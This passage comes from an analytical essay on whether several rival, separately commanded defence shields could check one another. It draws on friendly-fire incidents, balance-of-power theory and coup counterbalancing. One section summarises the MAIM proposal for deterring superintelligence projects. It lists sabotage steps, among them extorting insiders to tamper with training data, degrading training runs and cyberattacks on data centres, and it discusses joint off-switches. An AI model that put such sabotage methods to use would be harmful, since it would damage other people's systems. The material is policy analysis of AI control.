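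Golden Dome is far from finished. The Space Force is aiming for a first interceptor test in 2028, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon expects the system to cost about $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). A rival is even less likely to see software and these links from outside.

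On this evidence, missile defence belongs in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, yet no two missile shields have fought each other. One reason, according to his theory, is that a secure ability to retaliate has the same effect as an advantage for defence. Submarines provide most of that ability, because they are hard to find and their missiles pose little threat to other submarines. With shields against replicators or pathogens, there might be no equivalent ability to retaliate.

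Drexler's imaginary orbital shield would have avoided part of the problem. Because it fired only at massive flights of missiles, it would have let through the 40 that B had left after a first strike, so A could not have used it to escape retaliation. But B would have had to know that the shield followed this rule.

### Breaking in to look around

One way to find out is to break into A's computers. Ben Buchanan describes the trouble this causes in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Governments enter one another's networks partly for defence, because knowing an attacker's tools and plans makes it easier to block them. Getting in can take months, so a careful government does it long before it needs the access. But access that lets an intruder copy files may also let it destroy them. A government that finds the intruder can't easily tell which the intruder intends, and may reasonably prepare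 for the worse possibility.

Suppose B's engineers secretly enter A's launch system to check that it runs the published rules, and are reassured to find that it does. A week later, A's staff discover the intrusion. The same access would have let B ground every interceptor A owns, so to A the check looks like the first stage of an attack.

The danger is easy to overstate, because governments have found many intrusions without going to war over them. But most of those intrusions turned out to be spying, and the victims usually had weeks to investigate. The controllers could reduce the risk by inviting inspectors in and sending them data through a one-way link, which carries no commands back. B could then read A's code without being able to change it, but would still need to check that the interceptors ran the same code.

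### What inspectors could measure

Hardware is easier to check. At one of the interwar disarmament conferences, a committee of military experts classed weapons as purely defensive if they couldn't move under their own power, or could do so only after a long delay. By that standard, A's launchers should be fixed or slow to relocate. If the nearest rival base is 60 kilometres away, A's interceptors could have batteries that carry them only 20 kilometres. They should have no warheads able to break open a hangar, for the same reason that the delegates worried about heavy guns. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, so the interceptors should also be easy to detect. Each drone could carry a radio beacon and a serial number.

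Like the launch locks, these limits would take time to remove, so they are better evidence that the system is defensive than a software rule against attacking. Inspectors could weigh a drone and test its range without learning much about A's sensors or codes.

How much cheating the controllers could tolerate depends on the offence-defence balance. B has 350 interceptors and A has declared 500. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, A would need 1,050 and have to hide 550. If an attacker needs only one and a half times, A would need 525 and could hide the extra 25 in a large garage. Van Evera adds that governments keep more secrets when attack is easy, so inspection is hardest when the controllers most need it to catch small violations.

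Shields built this way couldn't pursue a rogue to its bases, so whoever had captured it could try again the next night. The fleets would still be in range of one another whenever they met over the city. A mistake could destroy the drones all three had in the air, though the damage would be much less likely to spread to their bases.

None of these limits would protect the people who live near A's launchers. If someone captured A, a drone that couldn't reach B's hangars could still reach every house within 20 kilometres.

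## When separately commanded defence systems mistake or disrupt one another

Armed forces and government agencies often run separate defences in the same airspace, though nobody has operated three shields over one coast. Some of these separate defences have fired at their own side or set off false alarms in one another's equipment.

### Patriots over Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army and four allied countries deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, each with a radar and missiles, to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same war zone in 30 days. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and probably destroyed every one. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, which New Lines Magazine's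 *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* identifies as a British Tornado, whose two crew members died, and a US Navy jet, whose pilot died.

The Patriots had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In one incident the system classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and in the other it classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Patriots worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. Relying on automation makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check each target, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

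With those proportions, most of the alarms from even an excellent classifier can be false. Suppose it recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for one. It would raise nine correct alarms and 41 false ones. The Patriots did much better, shooting down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of these eleven targets were still friendly.

A crew that doubted the software had little to check it against. Somebody in the coalition knew that each aircraft was friendly, but the battery that fired did not. The task force found that people tended to assume that Patriots, radar aircraft and warships routinely shared what they detected, but the communication links for this were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters.

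In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* attributes the lock-on to a mistake by the Patriot system. This is the closest real case to the collision over the port, because the pilot mistook another defence system's error for the start of an attack. It could easily have escalated, since the battery was allowed to defend itself against attacks on its radar.

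The task force wanted the military to fix the equipment that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft to the Patriots. It also recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the links between systems. It expected MEADS, a planned successor to Patriot with better connections to other defences, to provide much of this, but the US Army never fielded it.

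### What a missing reply means

Radar can show where an aircraft is and how fast it is moving, but often not whose it is. With identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery or fighter sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In Mode IV, the military version in use in 2003, both ends needed the same secret key, so an enemy could not simply make up a valid reply.

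Despite its name, IFF can only identify friends. An enemy aircraft won't reply, but a friendly one may not either if its transponder has failed or its crew has loaded the wrong key. The aircraft's body can block the signal, several replies can garble one another, and civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes. According to New Lines Magazine, the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that Mode IV performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

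Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an identification signal, that enemies never answer, and that there are a thousand friendly aircraft for every enemy. There will then be 20 silent friends for every enemy, so a silent aircraft is about 95% likely to be a friend. Crews therefore need other evidence, such as a flight plan, a safe corridor or the aircraft's behaviour. Visual identification also helps, but in 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq after looking at them.

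American forces have since replaced Mode IV with the more secure Mode 5. Better encryption would help defence systems avoid some accidents, but rivals would first have to share codes, and anyone who stole the codes could pass as a friend.

Capture is a harder problem for IFF. If someone captures A, its interceptors still have valid codes, so they will answer correctly all the way to the power station. B needs to know what A's controller is doing with an interceptor, but it can learn only who owns it from the reply. If B never fires at anything that answers correctly, it can't stop a captured A, but if it can override a correct answer, IFF no longer fully protects an innocent A from B's mistakes.

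### Three jets over Kuwait

A costlier accident happened on the second day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The fighters went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, which was morning in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their support.

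Early rumours blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with the first reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible*. The pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, writes Ryan in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. CENTCOM never said whether the missiles came from the ground or the air, so its account is consistent with either explanation. By June, Naylor (2026), in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior*, stated the fighter's role as fact, while Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called it uncorroborated.

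Unauthenticated videos seem to show the fighter close enough for its pilot to see the target. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) suggests that it fired heat-seeking missiles, in which case the American crews may have had no warning. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that hard to believe, especially three times. But the three mistakes may not have been independent, since a pilot who believed the whole formation was Iranian would have had the same reason to fire at each jet.

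Iranian aircraft were a real danger. In the same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian attack jets heading for an air base. Men who claimed to be Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis. They had an obvious interest in taking credit, but such a raid would help explain why a Kuwaiti pilot was ready to fire at fast jets as well as drones.

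*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in late September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. The public therefore doesn't know what the Kuwaiti pilot detected, what information was missing or what the two air forces have changed.

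A few days after the shootdown, The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) said it was unclear whether the pilot had fired on American aircraft deliberately. CENTCOM called it a mistake from the start, and that still seems the likelier explanation. B has to make the same distinction over the port, where A may be captured or only mistaken. It has ten minutes to do so, with no wreckage to examine or surviving crews to question.

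### Lasers on the Texas border

Separate command can cause trouble even within one government. In late February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 80 kilometres from El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that guards the border. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) dates the shootdown to Thursday 26 February, while *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) dates it a day earlier.

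The military had detected a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, according to a joint statement with CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic. The military apparently didn't know the drone was CBP's, and the statement doesn't explain why. Officials had counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day, and smugglers often use them. The military therefore had more reason to suspect an unknown drone than it would have had in Iraq, where almost everything in the air was friendly, but it also had far more drones to identify.

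Two weeks earlier, CBP had fired a laser of the same kind, borrowed from the Army, near El Paso. It had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed the city's airspace for a few hours. CBP thought it was shooting at a cartel's drone, but Altman and Newdick cite several reports that the target was a Mylar balloon.

After the Fort Hancock shootdown, the FAA extended the flight restrictions there until 24 June. Emergency flights could still enter if they contacted air traffic controllers, who would coordinate with the military. The restrictions protect other aircraft from the laser, but don't by themselves help its operators identify which drones belong to CBP. Three Democratic members of Congress blamed the administration for sidestepping a bill to train operators and improve communication between the agencies.

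### Phantom aircraft near Washington

Defences can also disrupt one another without anyone firing. Airliners carry equipment that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, much as IFF does, and alerts pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts about aircraft that did not exist, and one reported that "there was something diving straight onto us". A collision near the airport had killed 67 people a month earlier.

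In a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson wrote that the false alerts led to ten instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned landings. The FAA had traced the signals to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was running at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular range of radio frequencies, with filters to stop interference. According to the letter, the Secret Service operated it outside those limits and didn't notify the FAA. Funk (2025) reports in *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* that Senator Ted Cruz blamed both the Secret Service and the Navy, saying they went ahead with a test despite a warning from the FAA.

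In FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025), a Secret Service spokesperson says that the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day and had been coordinating with the FAA to avoid interference. The Navy didn't respond to FLYING. The denial might be literally true even if the equipment was on, because the Secret Service could have been responding to a suspected drone, a possibility raised in the House letter. But the FAA's findings, as the letter describes them, are hard to reconcile with the claim about coordination. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, opened an internal investigation.

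Neither system classified the other as a threat. The counter-drone equipment made false aircraft appear on the airliners' safety equipment, and the pilots responded as if the aircraft were real. C's jamming over the port could similarly create false targets on A's and B's sensors, but A and B would respond with armed interceptors.

### Why the accidents did not spread

These accidents all happened between allies or between agencies of the same state. They show that separate defences can collide without hostility, but they are much weaker evidence of how rivals would respond to such an accident.

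Suppose A shoots down some of B's aircraft. In any given week, a peaceful A has a one in 1,000 chance of doing this by accident, and an A that had decided to attack would do it 90% of the time. If A is an ally, B might have put the chance that A was about to attack at one in 10,000 before the shootdown. The shootdown raises that to about 8%, just below the 10% at which B does better to strike first. If A is a rival and B's initial estimate was 1%, the same shootdown raises it to about 90%.

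The United States and Kuwait were fighting off the same enemy, and their officials could talk before deciding how to respond. The F-16 pilot in 2003 probably had only seconds to decide, and fired. An automated shield would act more like that pilot unless its rules required it to wait.

The remedies also rely on trust. Safe corridors and advance notice work because each party tells the others where its aircraft will be. An honest controller might refuse to give a rival this information, since it would make those aircraft easier to attack.

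### The rates that would settle it

Forces under a single command also fire on their own side. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets and destroyed one, Task & Purpose reports. The Navy's inquiry blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units, according to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, which the Pentagon now calls "incorrect targeting". A single large defence system could make the same mistakes, so only the additional incidents caused by separate control are an argument against having several systems.

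Estimating how many extra collisions separate command would cause requires knowing how often separately commanded defences attack one another per encounter, and how often units under one command do. Both rates should include near misses, such as a radar locking on to a friendly unit without anyone firing. Comparing the risk of collision with the risk of capture would also require the rate at which controllers misuse shields and the share of collisions that grow into wider fighting.

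Of the cases here, only the Patriots' has a usable count of flights from which to calculate an error rate. If three shields made a hundred flights a day between them and had the Patriots' error rate, they would shoot down one another's flights almost twice a year. By comparison, the earlier rate of 10% per shield per decade would produce about three captures a century. But two shootdowns are too few for a good estimate, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 6,000. The Patriots' rate also comes from a war, when crews expected missiles at any moment.

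The peacetime rate is probably much lower. Airliners fly within reach of armed states' air defences every day, and those defences very rarely fire at them. Journalists don't report each time a battery correctly holds its fire, so a collection of reported accidents makes coordination look worse than it is. On the other hand, armed forces have reasons to keep their near misses quiet.

The controllers could measure the error rate by flying unarmed fleets over the coast and recording every time a rule would have fired by mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000 flights, they would need about 300,000 flights without an error. At a hundred flights a day, that would take more than eight years. The trial would also leave out the sudden attacks that make people and rules more likely to fire.

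## Whether the other shields would unite against a captured one

The controllers could fly unarmed fleets for eight years to learn how often their shields fire by mistake, but that trial would not show whether B and C would fight if someone captured A. The containment condition requires only that B and C together be able to defeat A. Whether they would do so is an old question in the study of international politics, where weaker parties are said to balance when they build up strength or ally against the strongest or most threatening one.

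### From Hume to Waltz

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) that ancient states already practised the balance of power, even if the phrase was modern. He cited Thucydides, who attributed the Peloponnesian War to a league of Greeks that had formed against Athens. After Athens declined, it usually joined the weaker side. It supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won at Leuctra in 371 BC, then immediately changed sides. The Athenians claimed to act out of generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the winner.

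Hume also collected cases in which states failed to balance against a stronger power. Rome never met a general alliance of the states it threatened. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral in Rome's war with Carthage until Hannibal appeared to be winning, then sided with him. Hiero of Syracuse was the only ruler in Roman history who seemed to Hume to understand the need for balance. Though an ally of Rome, he helped Carthage survive a revolt so that Rome would still have a rival. Charette argues in *David Hume's Balancing Act* that later scholars misread Hume as an early spokesman for a universal, scientific theory. The failures support Charette's argument, since they make balancing look like a sensible policy that rulers often neglect.

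Kenneth Waltz treated the balance of power as something close to a law in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He thought balances would form wherever states want to survive and no authority stands above them. A state that joins the stronger side helps create a power that nobody can later restrain, so weaker states tend to join one another instead. When something upsets a balance, another eventually forms, whether or not anyone intended it.

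Waltz predicted a pattern over long periods and did not claim to know what a given state would do in a given crisis. A balance that returned twenty years after a conquest would fit his theory, but the people in the port need B and C to act that night. The shield proposal therefore depends on something stronger. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) quotes a definition by Quincy Wright that is close to it, in which the system keeps every state convinced that if it attacked, "it would encounter an invincible combination of the others."

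### Strengths of 120, 100 and 80

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose worked out mathematically when such a system holds together. In their simplest model, a state's resources are also its military strength, so any group with more than half the resources can defeat the rest and divide the losers' resources. States want first to survive and second to gain resources. They can hand resources to one another, but nobody can enforce a promise.

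If shields A, B and C have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, the total is 300, and winning takes more than 150. No shield can win alone, but any two can defeat the third, because even the weakest pair, B and C, has 180.

Suppose that A and C plan to destroy B. They must agree to split the total of 300 equally afterwards, since whoever held more than 150 could then destroy the other. A therefore expects to gain 30 from the war. B can give A that 30 immediately, without a fight, which leaves A with 150, B with 70 and C with 80.

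B is then safe, at least in the model. A can't defeat B and C together, because they also have 150. C won't help A attack B, because if A gained anything it would hold more than half and could destroy C next. The same reasoning shows the least that each threatened shield must give up to be safe.

| Threatened shield | Cheapest concession | A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |
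| B | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| C | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |

The strongest shield gives up the most, because neither of its rivals is close to 150. More importantly for the proposal, every such bargain ends the containment condition. The concession that saves B leaves B and C together only equal to A, so they can no longer be sure of defeating A if someone later captures it.

*Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) explains the two kinds of stability in this theory. A system is stable when every state can guarantee its own survival. It is resource-stable when every state can also keep what it has. B's concession preserves the first kind of stability but gives up the second, and the new division then stays fixed.

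People often use "balance" more loosely, to mean that no single power rules everyone. That kind of balance can survive the loss of some members. If a fourth shield, D, joins with a strength of 10, the total becomes 310 and a winning group needs more than 155. Any two large shields still win without D, and one large shield plus D still loses. Nobody needs D as an ally, so the others can divide its drones and territory and remain balanced against one another.

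The model treats the result of every battle as certain, which makes the check look more reliable than it is. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) instead models three power-holders in conflicts with uncertain outcomes, where greater strength only improves the odds. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its strength, B and C together would beat A 60% of the time. Someone who had captured A and had little to lose might accept those odds.

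### Reasons to hold back

Stopping a captured shield uses up interceptors, but everybody it threatens benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Suppose that any one controller could stop it alone by using interceptors worth 10, and that each loses 100 if nobody does. Each would rather somebody else did it. If all of them are equally likely to wait, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 10% chance that all the others will also wait. With two controllers, the chance that neither acts is then 1%. With five, the chance that nobody acts is nearly 6%. Adding shields makes the group stronger but also makes each controller more likely to wait for the others.

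Similarly, Hume noticed that Britain was so eager to oppose France in their wars that its allies counted on British forces as if they were their own.

In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who distrust each other commit more resources early and leave less of the burden to their partners, which makes victory more likely. The weaker allies commit a larger share of what they have than the stronger ones do, the reverse of what the economist Mancur Olson had expected. Mutually suspicious shields might therefore contribute more against a captured one than friendly shields would, although these early purchases also start arms races.

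The problem is different over the port, where neither B nor C can win alone. Suppose that B loses 60 if A takes the city unopposed, 20 if B and C fight together, and 100 if B fights alone. B should fight only if it thinks C is more likely than not to join. C's controller has to make the same judgment about B, so both may want to stop A and still leave their fleets on the ground. An alliance that needs an hour to consult its members is unlikely to stop A.

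In 1805 Prussia stayed out while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, then went to war the following year and lost most of its army within weeks. Russia, after more defeats, allied with Napoleon in 1807. Waltz thought this kind of behaviour unwise, but a state that expects to lose may prefer a dangerous ally to an immediate invasion. C could ally with A in seconds by adding A's interceptors to its list of friendly aircraft.

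Even willing allies have to agree on who the aggressor is. In September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese saboteurs and used the incident to begin occupying the region. The League of Nations, whose members had promised to protect one another from aggression, sent a commission to investigate. The commission reported about a year later, after Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The officers' story was doubtful, but it was enough to hold off members who were already reluctant to fight.

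Disagreement between B and C can protect an innocent A from attack. Suppose each recognises a real capture 80% of the time and wrongly accuses an innocent A 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If they must agree before acting, they will respond to a real capture only 64% of the time instead of 80%, but they will attack an innocent A only 0.25% of the time instead of 5%.

An aggressor can also avoid giving the other two shields a clear reason to intervene. If A has 500 interceptors and the other two have 650 between them, whoever has captured A could add ten a month and erase their advantage in fifteen months. No single month's addition would seem worth a war. The other two would do best to intervene early, but that is when they would have the least evidence to act on.

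### Which rivals united in the past

Most of the theory grew out of modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. To see whether that was typical, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected studies of much older systems in *The Balance of Power in World History*, including Assyria and its neighbours, Greece and Persia, and Rome. In a companion article the same year, the three editors and six other scholars, including Deudney, compared eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years. They examined whether states tried to balance and whether the system stayed divided or fell under one power.

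A study of eight historical state systems found no general tendency toward balance. Assyria and Rome each came to dominate the states around them, and in China the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BC. States often tried to balance against the strongest power, but they left the effort to others, failed to copy the reforms that had made the conqueror strong, or were unsure which neighbour was the real danger. Eight cases is a small sample, and a historian could draw the boundaries of some of these systems differently, but the cases are enough to refute the claim that threatened states reliably unite in time.

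The difficulty of governing conquered territory often limited conquerors. Roman governors, for example, needed years to make a province useful. A captured shield might not have this difficulty, because the new controller of A could perhaps load A's software onto B's surviving drones in an afternoon.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises a review of four books, which concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the arguments and evidence. A weaker version may survive, in which states care about relative power because there is no higher authority, but a balance need not result. This version is plausible, but it gives a shield designer little reason to count on the other shields uniting against a captured one.

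The record is better in modern Europe, where states often united against a would-be dominant power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared five centuries of European coalitions with those in the wider maritime system and found that coalitions against the leading sea power were much less frequent. Greater concentration of power at sea led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

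Three fleets sharing one coast are more like European armies, since each can reach the others' bases. If that comparison holds, B and C would have a strong reason to unite against a captured A. But whoever captured A could try to look like a sea power by keeping the port open, lowering its fees and leaving the rival bases alone. B and C might then see no threat to themselves, even if the people under A's control were badly off.

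Systems with exactly three powers match the shield proposal most closely in number. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) studies three of them: the kingdoms that followed Alexander's empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and northern and southern China in the sixth. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, as the shield proposal requires. But Motin also argues that three-power systems are more warlike than those with two powers or many, and that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it.

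An alliance against a captured shield could fail because one ally attacks another, as happened in China's Three Kingdoms period. Shu and Wu, the two weaker kingdoms, mostly cooperated against Wei. But in 219, while Shu's leading general was fighting Wei, Wu attacked from behind and took the territory Shu had left lightly guarded. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and Wei's successor conquered Wu in 280. A shield that sent its fleet to fight a rogue would be exposed to its ally in the same way.

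### When the controllers divide the coast

The three controllers can also stay in balance without protecting anyone else. If they all colluded, A might take the port, B the power station and C the roads, each promising to ignore what the others did to the people there. This could happen without any controller being stronger than the rest or any outsider capturing a system.

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three steps between 1772 and 1795, until no Polish state remained. They took care over the size of their shares because none wanted another to gain too much, and this concern for the balance among themselves helped to destroy Poland.

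In Polborn and Polborn's model, two power-holders may combine to remove the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. Each may prefer a two-sided contest later to being the one left out now. The model also allows two to fight while the third stays out, so the third shield might not help one that is under attack.

The shields are supposed to watch one another so closely that no abuse goes unnoticed, but the same monitoring would help three dishonest controllers keep a deal among themselves. A price-fixing cartel is also easier to maintain when each firm can see at once what the others charge. A might find it worthwhile to break the deal and secretly move into B's zone if B wouldn't notice for three years, but has little reason to do so if B would know within the hour.

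Collusion is somewhat harder when there are more controllers and when people outside the bargain are shown the evidence. Brin's demand that the public be able to watch the watchers is stronger against collusion than against a sudden attack, because collusion takes time and leaves victims who can complain, though they would still need somebody able to act on the complaint. Rulers have faced a smaller version of this problem when they set up rival forces inside one state and then had to keep the commanders from conspiring.

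### Sabotage instead of an alliance

A check that one rival could apply alone would not need a coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a check for the race to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the world, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. Expecting sabotage, no state would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD).

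Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as extorting an insider to tamper with training data or quietly degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The lower steps cost little compared with the project they would ruin. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They therefore consider MAIM the default, already in force without a treaty.

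*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states would have to work to keep deterrence by sabotage stable. Each state should make its steps of escalation clear, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war, and should build its data centres far from cities. Inspections should separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. States should also agree not to fortify their projects, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Schelling gave the opposite advice about forces that can only retaliate, because protecting them calms a rival. Protecting a project that might soon dominate the rival would alarm it.

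Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the proposal appeared. MAD threatens retaliation for an attack that has visibly happened, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast of what a rival's computers might soon do. If the forecast is wrong, the saboteur is the aggressor, and the victim may respond by escalating in the same way.

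The forecast may also be hard to make. Jason Ross Arnold, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, called this an observability problem, because a state might miss a rival's breakthrough or imagine one that hadn't occurred. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a better training method might fit in a short document and need no new building. Hendrycks and colleagues propose espionage and inspection as a partial answer. These methods should work better while advanced AI still needs enormous data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could also help once it doesn't.

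Letting any rival act alone also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." If five rivals each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly believing this, a harmless project would face a 23% chance of attack every year. The first steps on the ladder do far less damage than a battle between fleets, so a somewhat higher error rate might be tolerable if the victim agrees.

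Sabotage usually delays an AI project without ending it, because the targeted state can repair its cooling system and restart the training run, perhaps in a better-hidden place. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last indefinitely, and hope that states will use it to build up verification. The equivalent for the shields would be a computer attack that grounds A's fleet. B could do this without waiting for C, but it would have to maintain secret access to A's launch system at all times, and A might discover that access.

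### Promises, tripwires and shared switches

The alternative is to make joint action more certain. In *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, Niou and Ordeshook compare a balance of power with collective security, in which everyone defends any victim. Collective security guarantees each country's safety, so countries can concentrate on becoming richer instead of watching their share of resources, as they must under a balance of power. But it is easier to upset, because a group of members may gain by abandoning it together, and when an attack comes, the rest may find it isn't in their interest to carry out the promised punishment. Niou and Ordeshook therefore see institutions as critical to holding it together.

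A treaty is the simplest such institution. Even the North Atlantic Treaty, often taken as the model of a firm promise, lets each ally take "such action as it deems necessary". B and C could commit themselves more firmly by stationing some of their staff and interceptors at each other's bases. If A attacked B, it would then hit C's staff and interceptors too, and C's controller would find it harder to stay out.

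They could go further and write the response into the shields' rules. If A fired on B's base, C would launch automatically, without an hour of consultation first. B's operators would no longer have to guess whether C was coming, and anyone planning to capture A would know that both fleets would respond.

If the shields had promised to attack any aggressor automatically, they would also attack a shield they had mistaken for one. Suppose each of the three shields has a 2% chance per year of looking like an aggressor when it isn't. If the other two always attacked at once, the chance of at least one wrongful joint attack in twenty years would be about 70%. Anyone who wanted a war would only need to fake the trigger. A minor quarrel between A and B would also bring in C, much as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in the other powers in 1914, even though none of those alliances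 was automated.

A firm promise may also make the protected party reckless. If B knows that C must come to its defence, B can patrol closer to A's bases and refuse reasonable compromises. C could insist that the promise lapse if B fired first, but in a clash over the port it might take days to establish who did.

Making only the mild measures automatic would reduce these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to stabilise mutual sabotage. If the shields had such a switch, codes from B and C together would ground A's fleet for an hour, but destroying it would still need a separate decision. B and C would lose almost nothing by using the switch, so neither would have much reason to leave the work to the other. If they were wrong to think A had been captured, A would lose an hour of protection but keep its fleet.

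That hour could still matter a great deal if the mist was a pathogen and only A had recognised it. Someone who captured A would try to disable the switch first, so inspectors would have to test it often. The switch would also greatly help colluders, because B and C could agree to divide the port between them without first having to defeat A's 500 interceptors.

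## Armed forces built to watch one another

Rulers who fear that their generals will seize power often create other armed forces to stop them. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is the closest historical test of the shield proposal, because several forces with separate commanders share one capital and each is supposed to stop another from misusing its weapons.

### Outside the chain of command

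The other forces may be presidential guards, militarized police or militias. In an interview with Hamilton College, the political scientist Erica De Bruin said it is crucial that they report to the regime independently of the army's chain of command. A guard might answer to the president and the police to the interior minister, so a general would have no authority to keep either in its barracks. These forces also need access to the places that plotters must seize, because a militia on a distant frontier might arrive too late even if it outnumbered the plotters.

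In August 1982, for example, junior members of Kenya's air force seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Loyal army units and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, defeated them within about a day.

### Fewer successes, but no fewer attempts

Moi's rescue doesn't show that counterbalancing works, since he might have survived anyway. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The page for Susan Liebell's podcast interview about De Bruin's 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups D'État*, gives 100 countries, but 110 is the right figure, because De Bruin also uses it in her own summary of the book, *6+1 Questions* (2021). According to that summary, she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to find out who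 commanded each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed. She included rulers who counterbalanced and fell, whereas many earlier studies had looked mainly at those who stayed in power.

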